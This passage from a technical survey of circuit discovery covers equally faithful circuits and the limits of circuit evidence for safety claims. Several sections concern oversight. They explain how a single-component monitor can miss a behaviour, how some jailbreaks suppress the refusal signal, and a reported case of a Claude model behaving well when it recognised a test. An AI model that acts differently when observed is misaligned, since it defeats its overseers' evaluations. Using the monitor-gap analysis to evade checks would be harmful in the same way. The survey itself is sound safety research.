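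The earlier component that adds an AND gate and an OR gate, $y=a_1a_2+(b_1+b_2-b_1b_2)$, falls in between. With $\varepsilon=0$ and at most three edges, there are two acceptable circuits, each containing both $a$ edges and one $b$ edge. The core is $\{a_1,a_2\}$, and the reach includes all four edges. If the tolerance rises to 1, so that half the output is enough, the core is empty because $b_1$ alone and the pair of $a$ edges both qualify and share no edge.

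Membership in the core depends on the tolerance and the size limit. Raising either can add circuits to a nonempty set but never remove any, so the core can only shrink and the reach can only grow.

The reach can grow too large to be useful. Suppose that adding edges never harms faithfulness and that the smallest acceptable circuit has $m$ edges. With a limit of $m+1$ edges, any other edge in the model can be added to that circuit, so the reach is the entire graph. A researcher can avoid this by counting only circuits that would become unacceptable if any edges were removed. The range of importance does not have this problem, because an irrelevant edge has an importance of zero in every circuit.

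Computing these quantities exactly requires the complete set, which can be found for tiny networks such as those Méloux and colleagues searched exhaustively. *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2024) studies the units shared by all minimal sufficient circuits, which form the core when there is no size limit. It proves that many circuit-discovery problems are intractable, even to approximate.

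In a language model, researchers see only the circuits their searches find, but they know in which direction the resulting estimates can be wrong. The edges shared by all the circuits found include the whole core and perhaps others. Every edge that appears in at least one of them belongs to the reach, but the reach may include more edges. The true range of importance is at least as wide as the observed one. One acceptable circuit without an edge proves that the edge is not in the core, but finding circuits that contain the edge proves that it is in the core only if they are all the acceptable circuits.

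### What removing edges can prove

Removing edges from the full model can answer some questions that sampling circuits cannot. Here, a circuit of any size counts as faithful if its unfaithfulness is at most $\varepsilon$, and removing a set of edges ends the behavior if the remaining circuit is not faithful. If adding edges to a faithful circuit never makes it unfaithful, then removing a set $B$ ends the behavior exactly when $B$ contains at least one edge of every faithful circuit.

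The proof has two parts:

- Suppose that $B$ touches every faithful circuit. The remaining model $E\setminus B$ contains no edge of $B$, so it cannot be faithful, and the behavior ends.
- Suppose that $B$ misses some faithful circuit $C$. Then $E\setminus B$ contains all of $C$, plus other edges. By assumption, those extra edges do no harm, so $E\setminus B$ is faithful and the behavior survives.

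Only the argument for survival uses the assumption. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) prove an equivalent result in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*. They call the assumption monotonicity, and they define a blocking set as a set that contains at least one edge from every faithful circuit. They also prove the converse, that a smallest set of edges containing at least one edge from every blocking set is a smallest faithful circuit.

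In the OR gate, removing $a$ leaves the circuit $\{b\}$ intact, so the behavior survives until both edges are removed. In the two-gate component with zero tolerance, removing either $a$ edge ends the behavior, and so does removing both $b$ edges. The smallest sets that include at least one edge from each of these blocking sets contain both $a$ edges and one $b$ edge. These are the two smallest faithful circuits.

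The result also implies that, under the assumption and with no size limit, an edge belongs to the core exactly when removing it alone ends the behavior. Removing each edge separately would therefore find the whole core without a search through circuits.

A size limit can make the core larger, because circuits above the limit no longer count. For example, a model might produce a behavior if it has either edge $a$ or both $b$ and $c$. With a limit of one edge, $\{a\}$ is the only acceptable circuit, so $a$ is the core. But removing $a$ does not end the behavior, because the model can still produce it through $b$ and $c$.

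Chen, Jin and colleagues found three edges that appeared in all their sparse circuits and seemed essential there. Yet removing any one of them from the full model did almost no harm, perhaps because larger circuits can do without it.

### Components that work against the answer

Adding an edge can harm faithfulness if the edge carries a signal that works against the answer. Hadad and colleagues give an example with three components that all have the value $x$ for inputs between 0 and 1. The network's output is

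$$v_1-v_2+v_3=x.$$

Zero ablation of different components gives the following outputs:

| Active components | Output | Faithful |
|---|---|---|
| $v_3$ | $x$ | yes |
| $v_1$ and $v_3$ | $2x$ | no |
| $v_2$ and $v_3$ | 0 | no |
| all three | $x$ | yes |

The circuit $\{v_3\}$ is faithful, but adding $v_1$ doubles the output and adding $v_2$ cancels it. Removing $v_1$ from the full network leaves nothing to offset $v_2$, so the output falls to zero even though $\{v_3\}$ is intact.

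Language models contain components of this kind, such as the heads in GPT-2 small that make the right name less likely. If an experimenter removes heads that support the right name, the opposing heads could cancel another route that would have been enough on its own. The toy network shows that this can happen, but not how often it does in a real model.

This limits what can be concluded from removing copying circuits from the Pythia models. The removals rule out a backup that works inside the damaged model, but they don't rule out an untouched circuit that would work in isolation, unless adding edges never harms faithfulness. The result is easier to interpret when the behavior survives, because the remaining model is itself a faithful circuit that the removal did not touch.

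Measuring faithfulness by the worst case can make the assumption more plausible. Hadad and colleagues require a circuit to match the full model for every input in a range and every permitted stand-in value. Adding a component then replaces a stand-in with a real value, which the worst-case test already covers. Their proof requires that any combination of activations from different inputs could also arise from a single input, which is demanding in a layered network because later activations depend on earlier ones.

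### Circuits that tie on one test and differ on another

A Rashomon set depends on the test that defines it. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) studied models that perform equally well on held-out data from the same source as their training data but behave differently on other data. They call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many such models.

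One of their examples is an epidemic model with two unknowns, the transmission rate $\beta$ and the average infectious period $D$. Early in an epidemic, when almost everyone is still susceptible, infections grow at a rate of about

$$\beta-\frac{1}{D}.$$

We can estimate the difference between the transmission rate and the recovery rate (one divided by the infectious period) from early case counts, but not the two rates separately. A transmission rate of 0.3 per day with an infectious period of 10 days gives a growth rate of 0.2 per day, and so does a transmission rate of 0.7 per day with an infectious period of two days. The standard epidemic equations then predict that about 30% of the population will be infected at the peak in the first case, but only about 5% in the second. D'Amour and colleagues plot an example in which the two peaks differ by orders of magnitude.

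They also trained 50 copies of an image classifier that differed only in the random seed. On ordinary test images, the copies had an average accuracy of 75.9%, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated images, the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A copy's accuracy on ordinary images poorly predicted how it would rank on pixelated ones. The wider spread is the evidence of underspecification, because a mismatch between training and test data alone could have lowered every copy's accuracy by the same amount.

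The OR gate shows the same problem in circuits. Suppose that both signals are present in every prompt used to find the circuit, but that other prompts contain only one of them:

| Signals present | Full model | Circuit $\{a\}$ | Circuit $\{b\}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a$ and $b$ | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| $a$ only | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| $b$ only | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The circuits perform equally well on the original prompts. A test on prompts with only $a$ favors the first circuit, and a test on prompts with only $b$ favors the second. If the specification includes all three kinds of prompt and allows no error, only the circuit $\{a,b\}$ qualifies. The core, previously empty, then contains both edges.

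The added prompts help because they separate signals that always coincide in prompts of the original kind. If no possible prompt separates the signals, comparing outputs cannot show which circuit is better.

Testing circuits on unfamiliar prompts is in one way easier than testing models, because researchers can run the full model to get the behavior the circuit should match. But the full model may behave erratically on prompts unlike anything in its training data. Matching it there may mean reproducing accidents of training, and a circuit that fails to match may still explain the model's behavior on ordinary prompts. Researchers therefore need to decide in advance which prompts their explanation should cover.

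### One model open to intervention

A Rashomon set contains competing models of a process in the world, and the statistician often has only data from that process. The members of a circuit set, however, are all parts of one model, and a researcher can run any intervention on that model and observe the result.

Each causal effect in the model therefore has a definite value once the specification is fixed. In the OR gate, one researcher may report $\{a\}$ and another $\{b\}$, but they can agree on the result of every experiment. These results don't determine which small circuit should summarize them, and neither researcher is missing a fact that would settle the choice.

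If two of Breiman's regression formulas disagree about which variable causes the outcome, an experiment that changes one of the variables could show that one formula is wrong, but in the OR gate, the tie remains after every experiment. The core, the reach and the ranges of importance are still definite properties of the model, even when no single circuit is.

Equally faithful circuits can play different roles when the model runs normally. A regression in a Rashomon set makes its predictions as fitted, but a circuit runs by itself only after an experimenter has ablated the rest of the model. Showing that a circuit belongs to the set is therefore not enough to show that the intact model uses it.

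### How often an edge appears

Repeated searches sample the set of acceptable circuits unevenly. For example, the OR gate has two smallest circuits, but ACDC returns the same one on every run unless the test order changes.

Random starting values do not make the sample fair either. In the learned-mask example, the edge with the higher starting value wins. Suppose the starting value for $a$ is drawn uniformly from 0.40 to 0.60, and the starting value for $b$ from 0.45 to 0.65. Edge $b$ then wins about 72% of the time. The two edges play identical roles in the model, so this percentage comes from the choice of starting ranges.

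D'Amour and colleagues found the same effect in their epidemic example, where changing the distribution of starting guesses for $D$ changed the distribution of forecasts. They warn that retraining a model with different seeds does not explore the whole set of good models. Marx and colleagues also warn that a sample of competing models can understate how much predictions vary across the full set.

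If an edge appears in 80% of runs, that figure estimates how likely another run is to include the edge, provided that the method, its settings and the way it draws random values stay the same. It is not the probability that the edge is part of the true circuit. In the OR gate, that probability isn't even defined, because there is no single true circuit.

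## Which safety claims survive

A circuit can support a safety claim even if the model has other equally faithful circuits, provided that the claim doesn't depend on what the others do. One example is enough to show that a circuit can produce refusals. Showing that removing a circuit will stop the model from deceiving people is harder, because another circuit might still produce the deception.

A safety case is "a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence", that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment, according to a standard definition quoted in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026). *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) lists mechanistic evidence as one of seven kinds a safety case can use. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, require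 every simplification in the argument to be "true enough" for the decision it supports. A circuit leaves out most of the model, so it is a simplification that can be true enough for one claim but badly misleading for another.

In the OR gate, for example, suppose that a researcher has found the circuit $\{a\}$ and does not know about $\{b\}$:

| Claim | What has to be true | In the OR gate |
|---|---|---|
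| This subgraph can produce the behavior | It is one faithful circuit | True: $a$ alone gives an output of 1 |
| This intervention changes the intact model's behavior by this much | The measurement is sound | True for any measured effect: removing $a$ changes the output by 0 |
| Removing this subgraph prevents the behavior | No other route can take over | False: $b$ still gives an output of 1 |
| A monitor reading this component will catch the behavior | The component carries a readable signal whenever the behavior occurs | False: a monitor on $a$ misses prompts with only $b$ |
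| The model acts by this mechanism and will generalize accordingly | The mechanism's predictions hold on new prompts | False: $\{a\}$ predicts 0 when only $b$ is present, but the model outputs 1 |
| The model has no mechanism for the behavior | No faithful circuit exists | False, although EAP finds neither edge |

Finding one circuit is enough to support the claim that a subgraph can produce the behavior, and a claim about a measured effect doesn't require a circuit. The other four claims require either evidence about circuits the search did not return or a direct test of the claim.

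### Circuits that can refuse

In *SafeEvo*, Yu, Huang and colleagues (2026) searched for refusal circuits in three base models. Base models refuse some harmful requests even without safety training. The researchers trained a mask over individual MLP neurons to make the circuit refuse and the rest of the model comply. The mask set every neuron outside the circuit to zero and left the attention heads on. Each circuit contains less than 1% of the neurons.

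| Base model | Refusals, full model | Refusals, circuit alone | Harmful answers, full model | Harmful answers, circuit removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 48% | 100% | 48% | 91% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 35% | 100% | 33% | 89% |
| Mistral-7B | 16% | 100% | 42% | 88% |

The refusal rates and the rates of harmful answers come from two different sets of requests, neither of which the search had used.

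These circuits can produce refusals, but they don't describe when the base model refuses. The full Llama model refuses about half of the requests, but its circuit refuses all of them. A circuit that refused every request, harmful or not, would also score 100%, because this test contains only harmful requests.

The circuits are not unique either. Independent searches at a single Llama checkpoint found circuits with an average overlap of 0.26, meaning they shared about 41% of their components. Random circuits of this density would overlap by about 0.004. Yu, Huang and colleagues conclude that the model implements refusal redundantly, but when they removed one circuit from a base model, refusals fell to less than 1%, whereas a working backup would have kept the model refusing. The circuits may all depend on the components they share. The search's loss function also favors this result, because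 it rewards finding circuits whose removal makes the model comply.

A circuit can be useful without being unique. Yu, Huang and colleagues confined safety training to the parameters of one refusal circuit. Compared with ordinary safety training, this lowered the share of harmful requests the model answered by an average of 2.3 percentage points with one training algorithm and 6.5 points with another. Confining the training to random circuits of the same size worked less well. These gains were measured on the finished models, so they stand even though another search would have chosen a different circuit.

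### Effects measured in the intact model

Researchers can also change whether a model refuses requests without finding a circuit, by adding a fixed vector, called a direction, to the model's activations or removing it from them. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, summarizes two findings from this work. In 2024, Arditi and colleagues found that removing a single direction suppressed refusals of harmful requests and that adding it caused refusals of harmless ones. In 2025, Wollschläger and colleagues found infinite families of directions that could all control refusal.

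The later finding undermines the idea of a single refusal direction, but it doesn't change the first direction's measured effect. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) extends such measurements to models that move information between tokens without attention. A refusal direction controlled refusal in four types of architecture, and a random direction had a far smaller effect.

*The Point of No Return* (2026) measures a similar effect on the sentence in a model's written reasoning that commits the model to a deceptive answer. When the researchers replaced the activations of selected attention heads with activations from honest reasoning, the likelihood of that sentence fell by 45% to 75% in four models. A control that pushed the same heads in a generally deceptive direction reduced it by only 4% to 21%. The patch therefore has a large effect that depends on what the researchers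 inserted. But 25% to 55% of the original likelihood remains, so the experiment does not support the claim that the patch prevents deception.

A safety case that cites a 75% reduction should state the model, prompts and stand-in values used to measure it, and give a reason to expect similar conditions when the model is deployed.

### Removing a circuit

*LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (Pandey, 2026) shows how a removal claim can hold in a small model and fail in a large one. The experiment concerns sycophancy, here meaning agreement with a user's false belief. Pandey ranked attention heads by how much their output changed between true and false statements, and separately by how much it changed between users with correct and mistaken beliefs. Across twelve models, a median of 67% of the top heads appeared in both rankings.

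In Gemma-2-2B, silencing the shared heads raised sycophancy from 28% to 81%, while factual accuracy went from 69% to 70%. These heads evidently help the model resist a mistaken user, and the rest of the model does not make up for their loss. In 70-billion-parameter models, restoring the heads' normal signals in a corrupted run still brought back the normal response, but replacing their signals with averages no longer showed that the heads were necessary.

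The failed necessity test is the study's most informative result for a claim about removal, because it is direct evidence that other parts of the model can compensate when these heads are removed. Pandey attributes the failure to redundancy but treats the test as uninformative at this scale.

Removing the sycophancy direction from the residual stream did affect behavior at that size, raising sycophancy in Llama-3.3-70B by 27 percentage points. A likely reason is that every component writes to this stream, so the intervention removes the signal whichever heads it came from.

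Testing heads one at a time can miss redundancy, as in the OR gate. *Can LLMs Lie?* (2025) reports that researchers zeroed each of the 64 heads in two layers individually, and that very few of these changes reduced the model's ability to lie on instruction. Some of the remaining heads may be able to replace one another.

The theory of blocking sets implies that stopping a behavior by removing components from the full model is stronger evidence for a safety claim than finding a circuit that can produce the behavior. But this evidence covers only the tested prompts, because a different kind of request could activate a route that none of those prompts activated.

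### Freezing a safety region

Developers would also like to protect safety behavior when a customer trains a model further. One proposal is to find the parameters responsible for refusal and freeze them while the other parameters change. Li, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?*, tested whether four published approaches could locate such a "safety region" consistently. A region is a set of parameters rather than a subgraph, but it raises the same question of whether there are alternatives.

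The researchers ran each approach on ten datasets of harmful requests and measured the overlap of the ten resulting regions as their intersection divided by their union. They then identified the parameters that matter for harmless requests, removed them from every region and measured the overlap again. SNIP and Wanda are two scoring rules within one of the approaches.

| Scoring method | Unit | Overlap of ten regions | Overlap without general-purpose parameters |
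|---|---|---|---|
| SNIP | single weight | 0.28–0.46 | 0.15–0.26 |
| Wanda | single weight | 0.55–0.72 | 0.25–0.37 |
| SafeNeuron | row or column of weights | 0.48–0.62 | 0.14–0.19 |
| NLSR | weight in a small trainable add-on | 0.01–0.45 | 0.001–0.09 |

The ranges cover different models and, for SNIP and Wanda, different thresholds. The fourth approach, SafeLayer, looks for a block of consecutive layers. Li and colleagues could not reproduce its second stage, so they report no overlap for it.

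These figures measure agreement between datasets within one method, not agreement between methods. They also look worse than the pairwise overlaps reported for circuits, because a parameter counts as shared only if it appears in all ten regions. A low ten-way score can therefore be consistent with good agreement between pairs. For example, if each dataset independently picks up 90% of a fixed pool of parameters, any two regions overlap by 0.82, but all ten overlap by only 0.35.

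The drop in agreement after removing general-purpose parameters is more troubling. Much of the agreement evidently came from parameters that the model needs for any request, so freezing them would protect other behavior as well as safety.

Agreement also depended on where the data came from. For SafeNeuron on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, nine of the ten datasets were samples from the same source. Adding one of these last reduced the overlap by only 3.3%, which made the regions appear to converge, but adding the dataset from a different source last reduced it by 23.7%.

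None of this proves that freezing fails, and Li and colleagues say that their results concern consistency, not effectiveness in particular settings. The direct evidence they review is contradictory. The original SafeNeuron and SafeLayer studies reported that freezing preserved safety during further training, but the study that introduced the SNIP and Wanda regions found that freezing did not stop fine-tuning attacks.

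A possible explanation is that other neurons compensate for the frozen ones. Further training is a harder test than ablation because it can create new routes around the frozen parameters, or change a later layer so that it overrides their output, while ablation reveals only routes that already exist. A developer who wants to rely on freezing has to test it against the kinds of training that customers or attackers might use.

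### Whether the damage is specific

Removing a circuit can also stop a behavior by damaging the model in general. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* measures this in five models on six tasks, including addition, indirect object identification and science questions. It defines a task's circuit as the components whose attribution scores are in the top 10% for at least half of the task's prompts.

Let $\Delta_A^B$ be the loss of accuracy on task $A$ after ablation of task $B$'s circuit, and let $n$ be the number of tasks. The specificity gap for task $A$ is

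$$\Delta_A^A-\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{B\neq A}\Delta_A^B.$$

It is large if removing a task's own circuit reduces performance on that task much more than removing another task's circuit does, and zero if both reduce it equally on average.

| Circuits made of | Gap, EAP-IG | Gap, relevance patching |
|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLPs | 0.7 points | 5.4 points |
| Individual MLP neurons | 29.4 points | 26.8 points |

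For most tasks, ablating a circuit of heads and MLPs did more damage than ablating a random set of the same size and composition. An experimenter who ran only that control would correctly conclude that the circuit was important for the task, but would be wrong to conclude that it was specific to the task.

Discarding the components that two tasks share did not solve the problem. For most tasks, removing the remaining components harmed other tasks at least as much as the task they were meant to explain. The exception was addition, where removing the exclusive components cut accuracy by 95% on addition and 25% on the other tasks.

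Neuron circuits are much more specific but vary from prompt to prompt. At the same settings, a task's neuron circuit covered a median of about 4% of the neurons selected for a single prompt, compared with 78% to 89% for circuits of heads and MLPs. A neuron circuit could therefore be a precise target on some prompts but miss most of the relevant neurons on others.

The choice of method also affected the circuits more than the choice of task did. For the same task, the component circuits found by EAP-IG and by relevance patching, which uses layer-wise relevance propagation as LRPEAP does, had an average overlap of 0.23. EAP-IG's circuits for two different tasks had an overlap of 0.56.

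None of the six tasks is a safety behavior, and the researchers note that their findings apply less directly to interventions on directions in activation space. Safety experiments can easily include the same check, as Pandey's did by measuring factual accuracy. The check is informative only if accuracy is above chance before the ablation. In Pandey's Qwen3-8B test, accuracy was 50% both before and after, which is what guessing would give on an even mix of true and false statements.

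### What a monitor can miss

A monitor can read any signal that reliably accompanies the behavior, whether or not it causes the behavior. A component therefore doesn't have to be in a circuit to be useful for monitoring, and being in one isn't enough. In the OR gate, if the two signals are equally common, a monitor on edge $a$ misses half of the cases where only one is present, while a monitor on the gate's output catches all of them. Monitoring later in the network helps when several routes meet there, but a monitor on the last layer may reveal little more than the model's answer does.

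A monitor can watch the right component and still miss the behavior if it reads the wrong signal. Pandey found that many of the heads involved in agreement about facts were also involved in agreement about contested opinions, but that they wrote in a nearly perpendicular direction in the opinion task. A monitor that uses these heads to detect factual errors could therefore miss a model echoing a user's opinions.

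*Minionese* summarizes work by Zhao and colleagues that separated a direction representing whether a request is harmful from one that triggers refusal. Some jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards, suppress the refusal signal but leave the harmfulness signal in place. A monitor could catch these attacks if it read the harmfulness direction but would miss them if it read the refusal direction.

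A monitor's accuracy can also depend on when it reads the model's internal signals. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) describes reasoning models in which the refusal signal drops suddenly, and traces the drop to a small number of attention heads that suppress the signal. A monitor that read the signal before the drop could predict a refusal when the model was about to comply.

There is no standard place to put a monitor. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) locates the heads most closely linked to refusal in the last fifth of a Llama and a Qwen model, but in early and middle parts of a Gemma model. *When Thinking Backfires* (2025) used a different search on reasoning models and found the most influential refusal heads in the lower layers. These results don't contradict one another, because the models and definitions differ, but a location found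 in one study may not work in another model.

The claim that a monitor will catch a behavior therefore needs a direct test. Developers have to produce the behavior in as many ways as they can, including ways not used to build the monitor, and count how often the monitor raises an alarm. In Gemma-2-2B, a probe that Pandey built for one of the two main tasks and used on the other ranked a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one 83% of the time. That is useful for research but weak for a safeguard that must catch rare events.

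### From a mechanism to a prediction

A claim about the mechanism behind a model's behavior matters for safety mainly because it lets us predict what the model will do. Circuits that score equally well on the tested prompts can differ on new ones, so these predictions need to be tested on new prompts too.

Pandey's study supports the mechanistic conclusion that these models often register a user's error internally and agree anyway. It also tests the rival explanation that the same heads appear in both rankings because all tasks reuse them. In Gemma-2-2B, 13 of the top 15 heads matched when the comparison task involved judging correctness, but only five did without that element.

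But the shared heads do not predict how often a model will be sycophantic. Llama-3.1-70B and Llama-3.3-70B have the same base weights but different later training. The newer model was sycophantic about a tenth as often, although the shared heads were still there. In a controlled version of this comparison, training against sycophancy reduced it by 93% in one model and 46% in another, but the probes carried over between tasks about as well as before.

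Silencing these heads makes sycophancy worse, so they carry a signal that works against it. Pandey describes such training as masking the circuit without removing it, which suggests that a harmful mechanism lies hidden in the model. But we can't tell from the heads' survival whether the components that produce agreement survived too.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) recommends testing every finding against explicit alternative hypotheses, because many interpretability methods produce plausible explanations even for networks with random weights. For a claim about generalization, this means writing down what each candidate mechanism predicts for a new situation before running the model on it. A successful prediction supports the claim even if the circuit isn't unique.

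### Claims of absence

Finding one mechanism refutes a claim that the model has none. A failed search is much weaker evidence for that claim, because the method may be unable to detect the mechanism, just as EAP cannot detect the OR gate.

A model's ordinary behavior is also a poor guide to what it contains. The Mistral base model refused only 16% of harmful requests, yet it contained a subgraph that refused all of them. A low rate of deception therefore doesn't show that a model lacks the parts needed to deceive.

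*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) recounts a well-known case in which Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a 0% rate of misaligned behavior on Anthropic's existing tests. The model had become much better at recognizing tests and behaved well when it did. When researchers subtracted a vector associated with this awareness, the rate rose to about 8%. The intervention changed the model, so the rate in ordinary use may not be 8%, but the result showed that the original 0% could not support a claim that misaligned behavior was absent.

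A failed search carries more weight if researchers know how often the search succeeds when there is something to find. Suppose that an auditor initially puts the chance of a hidden mechanism at 10%. If the search detects such mechanisms 90% of the time and never raises a false alarm, finding nothing lowers the chance to about 1%:

$$\frac{0.1\times0.1}{0.1\times0.1+0.9}\approx0.011.$$

With a detection rate of 50%, the chance falls only to about 5%.

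Researchers can estimate the detection rate by training a model to misbehave and asking auditors to find out how. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of this kind, in which AI agents given the paper's tool, which translates a model's activations into text, did better than agents without it. However, a mechanism that researchers have planted may be easier to find than one that arose by itself.

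### Safety work without full mechanisms

Much of this difficulty disappears if safety work doesn't need complete mechanisms. In their exhaustive study of small networks, Méloux and colleagues suggested that an explanation might only need to help people predict or control a model. Two leading interpretability teams have since moved in this direction. Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind announced in December 2025 that they had shifted from reverse-engineering networks to working directly on safety problems and measuring progress by experiment.

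Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports a similar shift at Anthropic. The interpretability team long aimed to explain models fully by breaking them into interpretable parts. It now prioritizes work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, including monitoring for misalignment that a model does not express in words and investigating the causes of unwanted behavior. One reason is that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so monitoring their written reasoning is less useful.

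The tool for translating activations is an example of this approach. It is trained to produce descriptions from which a second model can reconstruct the activations, but these descriptions can still be false. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used it to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before release, they found cases where the model treated a situation as a test without saying so. They then checked these findings with other methods. An auditor can use a finding confirmed this way without knowing which circuit produced the behavior.

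This is a good answer for interventions and monitors, whose value researchers can measure directly. It is less complete for investigations of why a model misbehaved. If two features of a situation could each have triggered the behavior alone, removing only one changes nothing, and an investigator who tests them separately could wrongly rule out both. Investigators therefore still need to look for alternative causes and remove them together.

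Tools built for a practical aim can still be unreliable. Lindsey's team does not yet consider its methods for translating activations dependable enough to be a primary line of defense. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, calls the assumption that mechanistic understanding makes systems safer largely untested. It asks whether other methods could do the same safety tasks as well, and recommends interpretability as one layer of protection among several.

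Some researchers think the retreat from full mechanisms is premature. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, Cammarata argues, as a working hypothesis, that individual neurons are much easier to understand than the field had believed. Almost no neurons in the last layer of an early image model were easy to interpret, but at least 99% were after ordinary improvements to the architecture, with the same size and training data. If the hypothesis is right, researchers could describe alternative circuits more easily and predict where they will differ, though several circuits could still explain the same behavior.

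## Combining circuits by consensus or certificate

If several searches return different circuits, a researcher can combine them by keeping the edges that appear in all the circuits (the intersection), in more than half of them (a majority vote) or in any of them (the union). In the OR gate, suppose that three searches return $\{a\}$, $\{a\}$ and $\{b\}$:

| Rule | Combined circuit | Output |
|---|---|---|
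| Intersection | empty | 0 |
| Majority vote | $\{a\}$ | 1 |
| Union | $\{a,b\}$ | 1 |

All three circuits work, but their intersection does not. The majority vote gives a working circuit but does not show that $b$ could replace $a$. The union contains both edges but does not show that they are alternatives, because an AND gate would give the same union.

Intersections can be informative when the circuits have in common a part that produces most of the behavior, as with the 11 edges common to the 20 DiscoGP circuits. But strict agreement can discard important parts. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* combines circuits from individual prompts and varies the share of prompts on which a unit must appear. Raising this threshold from 50% to 85% left almost none of the individual neurons. At 50%, removing the remaining neurons lowered accuracy by about 51 points more than removing random ones. At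 85%, the difference was between 5 and 19 points. Units that appear on many prompts aren't always important. On a Boolean logic task, the same heads and MLPs recurred across prompts, yet removing them did little more damage than removing random ones.

### A union that labels its edges

Chen, Zhu and colleagues make the union more informative by recording which search found each edge. One search corrupts edges in a clean run (noising), and the other restores edges in a corrupted run (denoising). An edge that only noising finds belongs to an AND gate, and an edge that only denoising finds belongs to an OR gate. An edge that both searches find contributes separately to a sum.

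In the earlier component with one gate of each type, the two searches find no edges in common, so their intersection is empty, but the labelled union describes both gates. The labels are reliable only if the two circuits are about the same size. Otherwise, an edge that contributes to a sum may fit only in the larger circuit and get the wrong label.

In GPT-2 small, the combined circuits were more complete than circuits from noising alone, about equally faithful, and less variable between runs. With Edge Pruning and 1,000-edge circuits for indirect object identification, combining the searches reduced the average number of edges that differed between two runs by about 90. With ACDC, the reduction was about 22.

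### Consensus across pruning settings

*CIRCUS* (Parekh, 2026) looks for edges that survive several reasonable pruning settings. The method starts with an attribution graph for one prompt and one predicted token. The nodes are mostly features, which are patterns that a separately trained model extracts from the activations, and each edge has a weight measuring the direct effect of one node on another. An analyst prunes the graph by setting one threshold for nodes and another for edges, each specifying how much of the total influence to keep.

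CIRCUS prunes the same graph under $B$ settings and computes each edge's inclusion frequency,

$$s(e)=\frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B}\mathbf{1}[e\in E^{(b)}],$$

where $E^{(b)}$ is the set of edges that survive setting $b$. It then sorts the edges into three classes:

- **Core:** $s(e)=1$, so the edge survives every setting.
- **Contingent:** $s(e)$ is at least 0.5 but less than 1.
- **Noise:** $s(e)$ is less than 0.5.

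In CIRCUS, the core is the consensus circuit. The core of a Rashomon set contains the edges shared by all acceptable circuits. The CIRCUS core differs because CIRCUS does not test whether each pruned graph is faithful.

The settings must not produce nested circuits. Parekh first used node and edge thresholds of (0.6, 0.95), (0.8, 0.98) and (0.9, 0.99). Each setting keeps everything the previous one kept, so the intersection is just the circuit from the strictest setting. To avoid this, Parekh then paired a strict node threshold with a loose edge threshold, as in (0.6, 0.99), and the reverse, as in (0.9, 0.95).

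The experiments used short factual prompts, 50 for Gemma-2-2B and 20 for Llama-3.2-1B. Influence retained is the sum of absolute edge weights in the circuit divided by the same sum for the full graph. Each comparison circuit has as many edges as the consensus circuit, chosen from the union either by influence or at random.

| Model and settings | Influence retained | Beats influence ranking | Beats random edges | Equals a single setting |
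|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, 3 nested | 0.82 | 50 of 50 | 37 of 50 | 50 of 50 |
| Gemma, 5 non-nested | 0.82 | 30 of 50 | 20 of 50 | 3 of 50 |
| Gemma, 9 non-nested | 0.81 | 47 of 50 | 37 of 50 | 8 of 50 |
| Llama, 3 nested | 0.89 | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Llama, 5 non-nested | 0.88 | 16 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Llama, 9 non-nested | 0.89 | 19 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |

The results for random edges are hard to reconcile with the definition of influence retained. Parekh reports that the consensus is about 40 times smaller than the union, so a random sample of the same size should contain about 2.5% of the union's weight. Such a sample would be very unlikely to match a consensus that retains 81%, yet with nine settings the consensus failed to beat random edges on 13 Gemma prompts. The counts of prompts on which the consensus beat random edges may come from a different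 calculation.

The patching experiment is better evidence because it intervenes on the model. Parekh copied the activations of the consensus nodes from a prompt with a different answer and measured how far the output moved toward that answer. Across 20 prompts, the average shift was 19.4, compared with 6.8 for the same number of random nodes. Patching every node in the union gave a shift of 34.2, which serves as the ceiling. The consensus nodes reached 57% of it and the random nodes 20%.

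This supports the choice of nodes, but it doesn't test the edges that CIRCUS assigns frequencies to. In a separate test with three settings, the correlation between an edge's frequency and the estimated effect of ablating it was only 0.29.

Parekh also notes that the method has no formal error guarantee. The frequencies describe only the chosen settings, so an edge that survives loose node thresholds but not strict ones can be labeled contingent or noise depending on how many loose and strict settings the analyst includes. Every setting also prunes the same graph, so checking whether they agree can't detect errors in the graph's weights.

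### Certificates against changes in the data

Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, vary the examples instead of the pruning settings, and they prove a guarantee. Their procedure works with any discovery method:

1. Delete each example from the dataset independently with probability $p$.
2. Run the discovery method on the remaining examples.
3. Repeat this 1,000 times and count how often each component or edge is selected.
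4. Certify it as in the circuit if its selection probability is above a threshold $\tau$, and as out if its probability of being left out is above $\tau$. Otherwise, abstain.

The final circuit contains only the components that the procedure certifies as belonging to it. A statistical test accounts for the error in estimating the probabilities from 1,000 runs.

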